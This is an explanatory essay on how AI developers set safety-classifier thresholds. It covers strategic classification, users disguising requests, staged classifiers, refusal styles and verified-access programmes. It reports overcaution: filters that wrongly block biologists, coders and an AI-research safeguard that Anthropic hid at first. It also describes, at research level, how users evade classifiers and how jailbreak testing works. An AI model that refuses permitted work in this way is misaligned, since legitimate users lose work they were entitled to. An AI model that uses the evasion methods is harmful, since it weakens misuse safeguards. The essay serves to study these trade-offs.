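A developer who wants to block fewer biologists can make the classifier more lenient, but it will then miss more misuse. Developers often cap false blocks and catch as much misuse as possible under the cap. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes using this method for Anthropic classifiers aimed at chemical weapons. The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that stopped the most jailbreaks within set limits, such as wrongly blocking at most 5% of single-message requests from WildChat.

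Setting the threshold from error rates measured beforehand works well if people send the same requests whatever the threshold is. If false refusals teach evasion, a stricter threshold also changes what people type, and the measured error rates no longer hold.

### Strategic classification

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts academic success. Once parents find out, they can buy books that nobody will read.

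The paper models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first and publishes a classifier f, which accepts an input (+1) or rejects it (−1). Contestant starts with an input x and can change it to y at a cost c(x, y), choosing y to maximise

f(y) − c(x, y).

Contestant gains 2 by moving from rejection to acceptance, so it alters its input only if doing so costs less than 2. Jury does well when its verdict on the altered input is right for the original. With a chatbot, Jury is the developer, acceptance means getting an answer, and the cost is the effort of disguising a request plus any loss in answer quality.

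Disguising a question can make the model's answer much worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) disguised hard science questions for Claude Opus 4 in two ways. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with the other.

A developer's best response to disguise is usually to make the filter stricter. Suppose a filter blocks requests that score 0.60 or more, and misusers can disguise their requests to lower the scores by up to 0.20. If the developer moves the threshold to 0.40, the filter again catches everything it would have caught without disguise. But it also blocks harmless requests that score between 0.40 and 0.60 unless the people who send them lower their scores too, so honest users now have a reason to disguise their requests.

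In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define "social burden" as the minimum effort that people who deserve to be accepted need to get accepted, on average. They prove that as a classifier becomes stricter, its accuracy rises to a peak and then falls, while the burden never falls. Greater strictness therefore trades a heavier burden on honest people for accuracy up to the peak, and past it leaves both them and the developer worse off. The burden can also fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and the gap grows as the developer makes the classifier more robust. On a chatbot, the disadvantaged group might be people writing in a second language, who could find it harder to reword a request.

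These models assume that everyone knows the classifier and responds to it perfectly, which Milli and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. They also assume that the effort needed to change an input is fixed. But if false refusals teach evasion, that effort falls with practice, so a strict filter's own refusals gradually make it easier to evade. Strictness would then probably start to backfire at a lower level than the models predict.

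Keeping the classifier secret is only a partial solution because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, information leaks and outsiders can learn about a classifier from its decisions. Secrecy does have an advantage, though. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said its hidden safeguards on frontier AI development could be narrower and have very few false positives.

Another idea is to make the threshold random. Zuo and Khalili (2026) prove in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* that a fixed threshold violates individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment, and that a suitably randomised classifier can satisfy it. But a chatbot user can try again. If a filter blocked a borderline request at random half of the time, someone who sent it four times would have a 94% chance of getting it through at least once, and would learn to resend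 blocked requests.

Some responses to a classifier are welcome. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies cases where people who change what a classifier sees also improve what it is meant to predict. A chatbot user who drops the dangerous part of a request has improved it in this sense. A user who clarifies a request that was harmless all along only gives the classifier better evidence. A developer who treats every rewording as gaming will penalise both kinds of change.

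### When a stricter filter catches less misuse

Suppose a strict filter catches 95% of undisguised misuse, a lenient one catches 90%, and disguising requests halves either rate. If a share d of misusers disguise their requests, a filter that catches a share r of undisguised misuse will catch r(1 − d/2) of all misuse.

| Misusers who disguise requests | Lenient filter catches | Strict filter catches |
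|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 95% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 90.25% |
| 20% | 81% | 85.5% |
| 30% | 76.5% | 80.75% |

The strict filter is better in every row, but the share of misusers who disguise their requests may depend on which filter the developer chooses. If 10% do so under the lenient filter, it catches 85.5% of misuse. If the strict filter's extra false blocks spread evasion skills until more than 20% of misusers disguise their requests, the strict filter catches less than 85.5% and also annoys more harmless people.

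The break-even point depends on how well disguise works. If disguised requests always got through, the strict filter would do worse than the lenient one once about 15% of misusers used disguise. If disguise lowered the catch rates by only a tenth, the break-even share would be 62%. Disguise may also work less well against a strict filter, as in the example where the developer moved the threshold to 0.40. If it halved the lenient filter's catch rate but cut the strict filter's by only a quarter, the break-even share would be 40%.

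It is hard to say whether false blocks could double the use of disguise among misusers. Misusers already have reasons to learn disguise, and a strict filter adds another by blocking more of their requests. Any resulting increase in disguise would come from correct blocks, so reducing false positives wouldn't prevent it. For a strict filter to perform worse than a looser one because of its false blocks, harmless users would have to pass on methods that misusers didn't already have, and there is little evidence that they do.

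### When harmless people use disguise too

Disguising a request can itself be a sign of misuse. For example, Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication with the model. Disguise becomes a less informative sign if harmless users start disguising their requests too.

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and misusers disguise 60% of their requests. The table shows what happens in a million requests if harmless users disguise 1% or 20% of theirs.

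| | 1% of harmless requests disguised | 20% of harmless requests disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised and harmful | 60 | 60 |
| Disguised and harmless | 9,999 | 199,980 |
| Share of disguised requests that are harmful | 0.6% | 0.03% |

In the first case, a harmful request is 60 times as likely as a harmless one to use disguise, so disguise is a useful clue even though most disguised requests are innocent. In the second, it is only three times as likely, and a reviewer would have to read about 3,300 disguised requests to find a harmful one, compared with about 170 in the first.

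Both of the developer's options have drawbacks. If the filter keeps blocking every disguised request, it will wrongly block about 200,000 requests per million instead of 10,000, and may lead still more people to disguise their requests. If the developer sets the filter to ignore disguise, the filter loses a clue that helps it detect 60% of the misuse.

A share of 20% is far higher than anything in the published logs. In Kireyev's data, users followed about 2% of refusals with jailbreak-style tactics. But if a filter blocks nearly everyone who works in a field such as biology, the share in that field could be much higher.

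### Anthropic's decisions on Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it sent almost all biology requests to a weaker model. With earlier models, it had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said in the launch announcement that it went further because well-resourced groups might want help with very risky research, and because models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of this class were better than AI systems built for work on proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This ability is useful for gene therapy, but also for designing a dangerous virus.

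A lot of useful biology involves dangerous material, so there is no obvious place to put the threshold. People who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic chose a wide "safety margin", its term for requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

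The company narrowed the margin in August after consulting experts and describing harmless uses in more detail in the classifier's rules. Everyday health questions and educational biology now usually get through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

The 85% drop in biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests includes both correct and mistaken ones. The company reports that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it hasn't published a catch rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from telling requests apart better and how much from being more lenient.

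*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the over-blocking had become a running joke by the time the classifier changed. The model was offline for most of June, so users had dealt with the original biology classifier for less than six weeks. We don't know how many of them learned to disguise their questions in that time, or how many of those stopped after the change.

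Anthropic moved in the opposite direction on cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. But it also causes more false blocks during routine coding.

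Anthropic says that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, and that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, programmers are putting up with extra false blocks to close a gap that the company considered minor. But closing it helped bring Fable 5 back after 19 days, and programmers would presumably rather have the model with more false blocks than not have it at all.

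The company also argues that a wide margin protects against disguise, because a weak disguise gets a user only as far as the margin, where requests are probably harmless anyway, and not to the dangerous material. The same reasoning supports lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.40, and the drawback is also the same, because most people whose requests fall in the margin are innocent.

Anthropic chose a wider cybersecurity margin for Fable 5.1 because the model had become more capable, but it also reduced false positives. Fable 5.2 still has strong safeguards in both fields, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

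### When one success could be catastrophic

A false refusal usually wastes a few minutes, while a biological attack could kill a great many people. Let B be the cost of a false block, H the harm from a successful misuse and p the chance that a request is harmful. If blocking a harmful request prevents the harm, a developer who wants to minimise the expected cost should block when

p / (1 − p) > B / H.

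If H is a million times B, the developer should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Those requests might include a lot of school biology. This calculation is a serious argument for what Anthropic did in June.

Adaptation adds another cost. Let q be the chance that one false block leads, through learning and sharing, to a successful misuse that wouldn't otherwise have happened. A false block then costs B + qH, and the rule becomes

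p / (1 − p) > B / H + q.

If q is 1 in 100,000, the developer should block only requests with more than about a 1 in 91,000 chance of being harmful. A larger H barely lowers this threshold, because it shrinks B/H but doesn't change q. A possible catastrophe therefore doesn't justify unlimited strictness. It makes the few minutes a false block wastes almost irrelevant, but it also makes any evasion the block teaches more dangerous.

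Nobody has measured q. For biological weapons, it is probably very small, because someone who learns a trick from a frustrated biologist would also need materials, laboratory skills and a wish to kill people. The trick would also have to work on requests that look much more dangerous than the biologist's.

The trick would usually have to work many times, too. Sharma and colleagues describe a simplified case in which an attacker needs help with a series of steps and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. If there are ten steps and they are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a disguise that works on one question may work on the next. Developers therefore worry most about a "universal" jailbreak, which works on nearly every question in a field. A pupil who gets one question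 about giraffes past a filter is very unlikely to have found a universal jailbreak.

### Staged classifiers

A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how Claude models responded when they had to screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. The small difference on toxins could be due to chance, but Opus refused far fewer harmless sequences.

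Anthropic's classifiers have improved in a similar way. Outside testers attacked Sharma and colleagues' first prototype for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers then wrote a much longer description of harmless content, trained on more varied data and reset the thresholds. The new version refused about 1.74% of traffic and also stopped more of the testers' earlier attacks. However, the testers had designed those attacks against the prototype and hadn't had a chance to adapt to the new version.

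The version for chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase was more noticeable among questions about chemistry. This version also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Staged classifiers reduce the harm from false positives. A classifier that needs little compute checks everything and passes anything suspicious to one that needs more, which makes the decision. A harmless request wrongly flagged by the first stage usually gets a second check instead of a refusal, so the developer can make that stage very sensitive without annoying many people. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the approach to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, whose first layer used little compute and quickly discarded most candidates.

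Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. A vulnerability here is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the request and the answer | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
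| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The probe in the last design is a simple formula applied to the chatbot's internal calculations, so it takes almost no extra compute. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05% of all traffic. More than 99% of the requests the probe flagged therefore still got an answer. The final score combines the probe's score with the classifier's. Since the two tend to make different mistakes, each can correct some of the other's.

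The robustness figures are based on very few successes. Testers found one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the last design and five in 569,000 on the third, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 0.05% refusal rate includes correct refusals, so the false positive rate must be lower. But it comes from a "shadow" deployment, in which the system scored live traffic without blocking any of it, so users had no reason to adapt.

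Even when the average is 0.05%, the errors can also fall disproportionately on scientists. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe, when tested alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

*Exstill* (2026), a review of how leading AI companies screen their traffic, points out that staging has a weakness because the second, stronger classifier checks only what the first one flags. Misuse disguised well enough to pass the first stage never reaches the second. If the first stage catches 98% of misuse and the second catches 95% of what it receives, the system catches about 93%. If disguise lowers the first figure to 60%, the system can't catch more than 60%, however good the second stage is.

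### Using the conversation and the account

A classifier that reads the request and the answer together can spot disguises that look innocent when either is read alone. In the comparison above, this roughly halved the rate at which testers found vulnerabilities, although they found only two in the new design. The new design also refused fewer live requests. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over several conversations and partly to find false positives, but this gives users less privacy.

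More context can also count against an innocent person. Someone who rewords a wrongly blocked question five times leaves a record that looks a lot like probing the filter. The classifier shouldn't treat the later attempts as evidence of bad intent unless a reviewer has confirmed that the first block was correct.

A filter's threshold can also depend on account history. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions that the company uses "a range of account trust signals" to reduce false positives, but doesn't list them. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 from new accounts is harmful, compared with 1 in 100,000 from accounts with a long harmless record. If a filter catches 95% of misuse and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, about 16% of its blocks on new accounts would be correct, but only 0.2% of those on old accounts. A more lenient threshold for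 old accounts would prevent many false blocks and miss little misuse, at least until misusers began to buy or steal old accounts. Under this policy, new users would be wrongly blocked more often than established ones, while they are still forming their habits.

Developers can also make probing more expensive. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model answers, to disrupt coordinated attacks. It limits the charge to the categories with the lowest false positive rates, which include biology but not cybersecurity. At Fable 5's launch price, a blocked question of 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) would cost about one cent, and 10,000 variations would cost $100. That might slow an automated attack, but it would hardly deter a person who tries twice. A biologist who attaches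 200,000 tokens of research papers would pay about $2 for each block, including the mistaken ones.

### Testing two thresholds on real users

Developers can't tell from a fixed set of test requests how people will adapt. They could instead choose two thresholds that are both safe enough to use and assign each to a random half of their customers for a few months. Each organisation should be kept in one half, since colleagues share workarounds. Reviewers would then count the harmless users in each half who disguise their requests, including requests on subjects where the two thresholds are the same.

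Real misuse is too rare to compare directly, so testers could again try users' methods on a fixed set of harmful requests, this time running the methods from each half of the users through the filter that half had faced. If the strict filter still caught more after several months, the developer would have good reason to keep it, provided the extra misuse it stopped was worth the extra false blocks. If its advantage had shrunk or disappeared, the developer would know that some of those false blocks were adding no protection.

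## Explaining refusals and offering permitted routes

Even with a carefully set threshold, the classifier will flag some harmless requests, so the developer has to decide what those users see. Suppose a teacher asks for experiments with household chemicals. The system could give a flat refusal, with no reason, or an explained refusal, with a reason such as the danger of some mixtures. In a redirection, it would decline but offer something related, such as advice on laboratory safety. A partial answer would describe the kinds of reaction that pupils enjoy, without quantities or steps. With fallback, a weaker model would answer the question.

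A flat refusal leaves the teacher guessing at the cause, while a partial answer may be enough to plan the lesson, so the choice between them could affect what the teacher does next. But most research on refusals has measured how people feel about them, which is easier than finding out what people do afterwards.

### How people rate different refusals

*"As an AI language model, I cannot"* (Wester et al., 2024) compared several ways of refusing a request. Participants found brief denials that gave no reason the most frustrating and least useful. They generally liked denials that steered them towards something else.

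Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, added partial answers to the comparison and varied people's motives. They recruited 480 people in the United States, who each asked four mock chatbots two questions apiece. Before each question, participants read a motive to imagine. The question about household chemicals, for example, came either from a science teacher planning a safe lesson or from someone hoping to cause a dangerous reaction. Each chatbot answered one question fully and gave one of four kinds of refusal to the other, all of which GPT-4o had written in advance. Participants then rated each reply on scales from 1 to 7, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings.

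People rated flat refusals lowest. Compared with a full answer, a partial answer lowered ratings by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Explained refusals and redirections fell in between. People rated explained refusals slightly higher than redirections, mainly because they found them more transparent.

The imagined motive made almost no difference to the ratings overall. How well the reply matched people's expectations mattered most. The kind of reply also influenced what participants thought the chatbot should have done, even after Zheng and colleagues accounted for the motive. People may therefore judge a safeguard partly by the behaviour they are used to. If so, a chatbot that often refuses harmless questions could make refusal seem normal.

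People dislike partial answers less than other kinds of refusal, but chatbots rarely give them. Zheng and colleagues tested nine models and found that they used partial answers less often than other kinds of refusal. Reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training, may be part of the reason. Several of the reward models tested gave partial answers their lowest scores, so training with them would push a chatbot towards refusals that people like less.

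### Why a popular refusal may not reduce evasion

These ratings are poor evidence about evasion. Participants could not rephrase a question or open a new conversation, and they had no real need for the answer. Zheng and colleagues also could not check whether participants stayed in their assigned roles. Participants liked a full answer best even when they were imagining a harmful motive, so a developer that maximised satisfaction would end up removing the safeguard.

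A refusal that users like better could lead to more evasion, because more people continue the conversation. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people get a flat refusal, 100 of them write again, and 20% of those disguise the request, which makes 20 people. Another 1,000 get a partial answer and are happier with it, so 400 write again. Only 6% of those disguise the request, but that makes 24 people. Some of the others will ask innocent follow-up questions that gradually fill in what the chatbot left out, which is hard to distinguish from a deliberate attempt to get the answer in pieces.

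Another drawback of the study's partial answers is that they come with no statement that anything is missing. Zheng and colleagues define them as "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". Participants noticed that these answers were less complete than full ones, but a person who needs the missing detail may not realise that the chatbot withheld it on purpose, and could rely on an answer that omits an important warning. Someone who doesn't know about a refusal also can't appeal against it. A developer could add a sentence admitting that the answer is incomplete, though the study can't show how much of the advantage would remain.

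### Training a model to give safe answers

In August 2025, OpenAI described a way of training chatbots to do something similar. Older training taught a model to judge whether a request was acceptable, then comply or refuse. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) judges the answer instead. During training, each answer gets one score for how helpful it is and another for how safe it is, and the model's reward is the two multiplied together:

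reward = helpfulness × safety.

If both scores run from 0 to 1, a detailed but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, also giving 0.1. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, giving 0.6, so training favors it. An open refusal that offers a useful alternative can also score well, so a safe completion doesn't have to hide that the model is withholding something.

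OpenAI used this method for GPT-5 and reported that it made the model both safer and more helpful, especially on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. When the model did give an unsafe answer, it tended to be less severe.

Safe completions could reduce one kind of evasion, because users gain little by inventing a profession or a harmless purpose if the answer depends mainly on how dangerous it would be in anyone's hands. Explaining a real profession or purpose would also make little difference, so a penetration tester with a signed contract would get the same general answer as a stranger. The method therefore suits people who need only general information, but gives professionals who need the details a reason to look elsewhere. OpenAI's comparisons didn't track whether fewer users went on to disguise requests.

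### What an explanation teaches

A chatbot can explain a refusal by saying that it can't do the task, that the company's rules forbid it, or that the request is wrong. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and sorted the models' reasons for refusing. Most models relied mainly on moral reasons. They often softened a refusal by offering a safer alternative, but seldom by expressing sympathy or otherwise attending to the user's feelings.

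The prompts were harmful, so some of the moral criticism was presumably deserved. A user with a harmless request has more reason to resent the same criticism. Li and colleagues suggest that the reason given for a refusal may affect whether people change their behavior, distrust the model or just rephrase, but they didn't test this. Until someone does, it makes sense for developers to have the chatbot say that the filter can't clear a flagged request, rather than that the user shouldn't have asked. This would also be more accurate, since most flagged requests can be innocent when misuse is rare.

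Some of the best evidence on how explanations affect later behaviour comes from Reddit. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert examined a sample of 32 million posts and found that when moderators explained a removal, the user was less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for chatbots, where nearly all explanations would have to be automatic.

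The study did not assign explanations at random, so communities that explain removals may differ from those that don't in ways the researchers' statistical models missed. It is also unclear what the users learned, since fewer later removals could mean either that they followed the rules more closely or that they hid violations from moderators.

Reddit's explanations often taught users a community's norms, which is useful to someone who has broken one. But a user who gets a false refusal hasn't broken a rule. A biologist who learns that the name of a virus triggered the filter has discovered a flaw in the filter, and the obvious way to use that knowledge is to avoid the name next time. So the Reddit result may not apply to false positives, even if explanations there did make people more likely to follow the rules.

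To clarify a request honestly, a person needs to know roughly why it was flagged. "This was flagged as possible work on dangerous viruses" is enough for a student to explain that the question comes from a textbook. Highlighting the exact phrase would help the student little more, but would make it much easier to disguise a request, as the masked words in Roblox's chat filter did. A developer can get most of the benefit of an explanation by naming a broad category and what the person can do next. Someone probing the filter learns something from a category the first time they see it, but almost nothing when it appears again.

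Nahar and colleagues' experiment suggests that an explanation also loses value if people see it too often, although their chatbot cited a lack of information rather than danger.

### When Anthropic hid a safeguard

Anthropic did the opposite when it hid Fable 5's safeguard on frontier AI development, hoping to release the model quickly and with few false positives. Two days after the launch, the company admitted that this was "the wrong tradeoff", as quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic promised that every flagged request would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, as already happened for cybersecurity and biology, and that software developers would receive a reason for each refusal.

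Hiding a safeguard makes it harder to probe, as Anthropic argued, but it also keeps honest users from clarifying a request, reporting the error or switching to another model. Since the system card had disclosed the policy, anyone working on language models also had reason to wonder whether a poor answer was an ordinary mistake or was caused by the safeguard, even if the safeguard rarely acted.

Anthropic's concern about probing applies to whether users can see that a filter has blocked them, not to how much the developer explains. Users who can see a block can already compare one attempt with the next, and adding a broad category to the notice helps a determined prober much less than the notice itself does. The concern is therefore not a good reason to leave visible blocks unexplained.

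Explaining a refusal won't satisfy users who object to the rule itself. Willison welcomed making the safeguard visible but would have preferred Anthropic to stop restricting this kind of work altogether.

### Reports, appeals and verified access

A person who has been wrongly blocked may have three permitted routes: reporting the mistake to the developer, appealing to have the decision reversed, or applying for verified access, which relaxes the safeguard in advance for people who have shown who they are and what work they do.

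Error reports are the easiest route to offer, but they mostly help future users. OpenAI asks security professionals who think a safeguard has wrongly blocked them to send its support staff the exact error, the time, the model and a short description of the task, leaving out anything confidential. Gathering all this could easily take longer than rewording the request, and the person may not get an answer that day. A company that wants people to report errors should fill in the technical details automatically and say later whether it fixed the problem. Otherwise people may feel ignored, as some employees in Kirlappos and colleagues' study did.

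An appeal is useful only if it is quick enough for the task. A biologist can wait a day for a decision about a month-long project, but won't wait a day to find out what a term in a paper means. One option is an immediate second check by a stronger classifier, which reads the user's explanation together with the original request. But people may learn which explanations work and reuse them when they aren't true. The check should therefore depend mostly on whether the answer would be dangerous, and the explanation should count only in borderline cases.

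Verified access suits people who repeatedly run into the same block. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, sets out three tiers for its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
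| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

Individuals need a paid plan and a physical government ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept digital driving licences, student cards or temporary paper documents. An outside company, Persona, holds the documents and selfies. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that they follow certain security practices, which become stricter for the lowest tier on 15 December.

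Red Team Access takes more work to get. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with security certificates, and provide evidence of recent work, such as a redacted report. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, but work for clients requires a separate approval for each service.

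Members must generally let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. Approved users may still run into some false blocks, and safeguards in other fields, such as biology, are unchanged.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, puts more emphasis on account security. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key (a small device that proves who is signing in). A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. Approval for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on some models, but OpenAI's Astra model keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has the higher tier. When OpenAI described the programme in mid-2026, approval covered only internal work and didn't exempt members from data retention.

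Life scientists have fewer options. Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It has since introduced a verification programme that gives life-science professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is limited to selected institutions with a service agreement, which apply through their account representative. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on subjects that could be misused, but no help with weapons. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers.

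### When verification becomes another obstacle

In November 2026, a software developer in Estonia described asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product. The tool found a flaw that would take one line to fix, but a safeguard then stopped the work. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) rejects verified access because of the wait, the identity document, the data conditions and the chance of being turned down. The developer was most indignant about needing "Approval to appropriately protect your own service!" The developer used GLM 5.3, an openly available model, to confirm the flaw, fix it and check that the fix worked.

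The post overstates the data conditions, since some organisations can now keep an existing exemption. But Anthropic says people don't need verification to review code or patch known issues, so the block may well have been a mistake by the company's own standards. If so, verification was a burdensome remedy for a false positive on a one-line fix. The developer left, and didn't report disguising anything. One angry post can't show how common this is.

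Whether applying for verification is worth the trouble depends on how often a person is wrongly blocked. If an application takes two hours to prepare and each false block wastes five minutes, the applicant must avoid 24 blocks to recover the time. That takes 12 days for a security researcher who is wrongly blocked twice a day, but two years for someone who is wrongly blocked once a month. Verification therefore can't do much for the many people who only occasionally meet false blocks, even if they all qualify.

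Many users don't qualify for these schemes. Anthropic's programme excludes people on its free plan, and an independent penetration tester can't get Red Team Access as an individual. OpenAI turns down anyone whose identity check shows they are under 18, and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Its life-science programme excludes laboratories without a service agreement. A pupil with a question about natural selection has no realistic route under any of these schemes. Students, freelancers and people in small or new organisations are likely to be over-represented among those excluded, although they may have the same harmless reasons for asking as an employee of a large company.

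The restrictions exist because relaxing the filter for a verified group, as for long-standing accounts, is safe only if almost nobody in the group intends harm. Checks that anyone could pass wouldn't ensure that. Even strict checks can't guarantee good intentions, because an employee with a genuine certificate can misuse access. OpenAI says it doesn't expect its identity and professional checks to prevent all misuse, and combines them with other safeguards.

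An unexplained rejection can leave an honest applicant worse off, since the company now seems to distrust the person as well as the request. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who had been approved in April couldn't add the newly required security settings to a work account. On the advice of support staff, the user opened a personal account, passed the identity check and was then told the account might be ineligible. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an apparent reply from support staff states that verification "does not support retries or appeals".

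By November, OpenAI was allowing another attempt in some cases, but its support staff still couldn't override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. The company had also removed some Daybreak Blue users' access because of its own technical error. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but didn't guarantee approval. Losing access despite following every rule gives a person a strong reason to stop relying on the official route.

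Companies could avoid some of this by giving temporary access while they correct their own errors and offering a human review when an automated identity check fails. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, and applicants for a higher tier who qualify only for a lower one can use the lower one while they wait.

### A trial of refusal designs

To find out which refusals reduce evasion, a developer could randomly assign users to flat refusal, explained refusal, redirection, partial answer or fallback, and compare what they do. It could keep each user on the same design for a month so that habits have time to form. Colleagues who share an account or an organisation should get the same design. Partial answers should state that they are incomplete.

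When a filter blocks a request, the developer can't know whether it is harmless. The trial should therefore include every flagged request for which all five designs would be safe even if the user had bad intentions. More dangerous requests should still get the usual block. Reviewers would later pick out the harmless requests without seeing which reply the user got or what happened next.

For each harmless request, evaluators would record whether the person clarified it, disguised it, sent it again unchanged, used a permitted route, accepted the reply or left. They would include anything the person did in a new conversation within a day. A follow-up question to a partial answer should count as disguise only if it misleads the safeguard. A short survey could ask a sample of users whether they got what they needed, whether they went to another service and whether they realised the chatbot had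 withheld something.

In the second month, everyone would get the same kind of refusal. If people who started with flat refusals still disguised more of their requests on new subjects, the difference would probably come from what they learned in the first month. As in the threshold comparison, the count should include people who left.

The trial would have to be large. If 2% of people disguise a request after a flat refusal and another design reduces this to 1.5%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 10,800 people in each group. Comparing four designs against flat refusal, with a stricter statistical threshold to limit chance findings, requires about 15,300 people in each group, or roughly 77,000 in all. Assigning colleagues to the same group would raise the number further.

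The developer should also have paid testers try a fixed set of harmful requests against each design, and count how many attempts they need to get past the safeguard. An explanation that helps biologists may not be worth including if it halves the number of attempts testers need.

| Design | Results that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Flat refusal | Harmless users disguise requests and leave no more often than under the other designs, and testers need more attempts |
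| Explained refusal | More people clarify honestly, fewer disguise requests in the second month, and testers gain little |
| Redirection | People complete their task with the alternative and don't return to the original request |
| Partial answer | People stop retrying because they have enough information, and they know that something is missing |
| Fallback | Few people retry or leave, they notice the change of model, and the weaker answers are accurate |

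Half of the users in each group should also get a button that requests an immediate second check. If, for example, explanations reduced disguise from 2% to 1.9% and the button reduced it to 1.2%, whichever refusal people saw, the developer should spend its money on faster and more accurate reviews and worry less about the wording.
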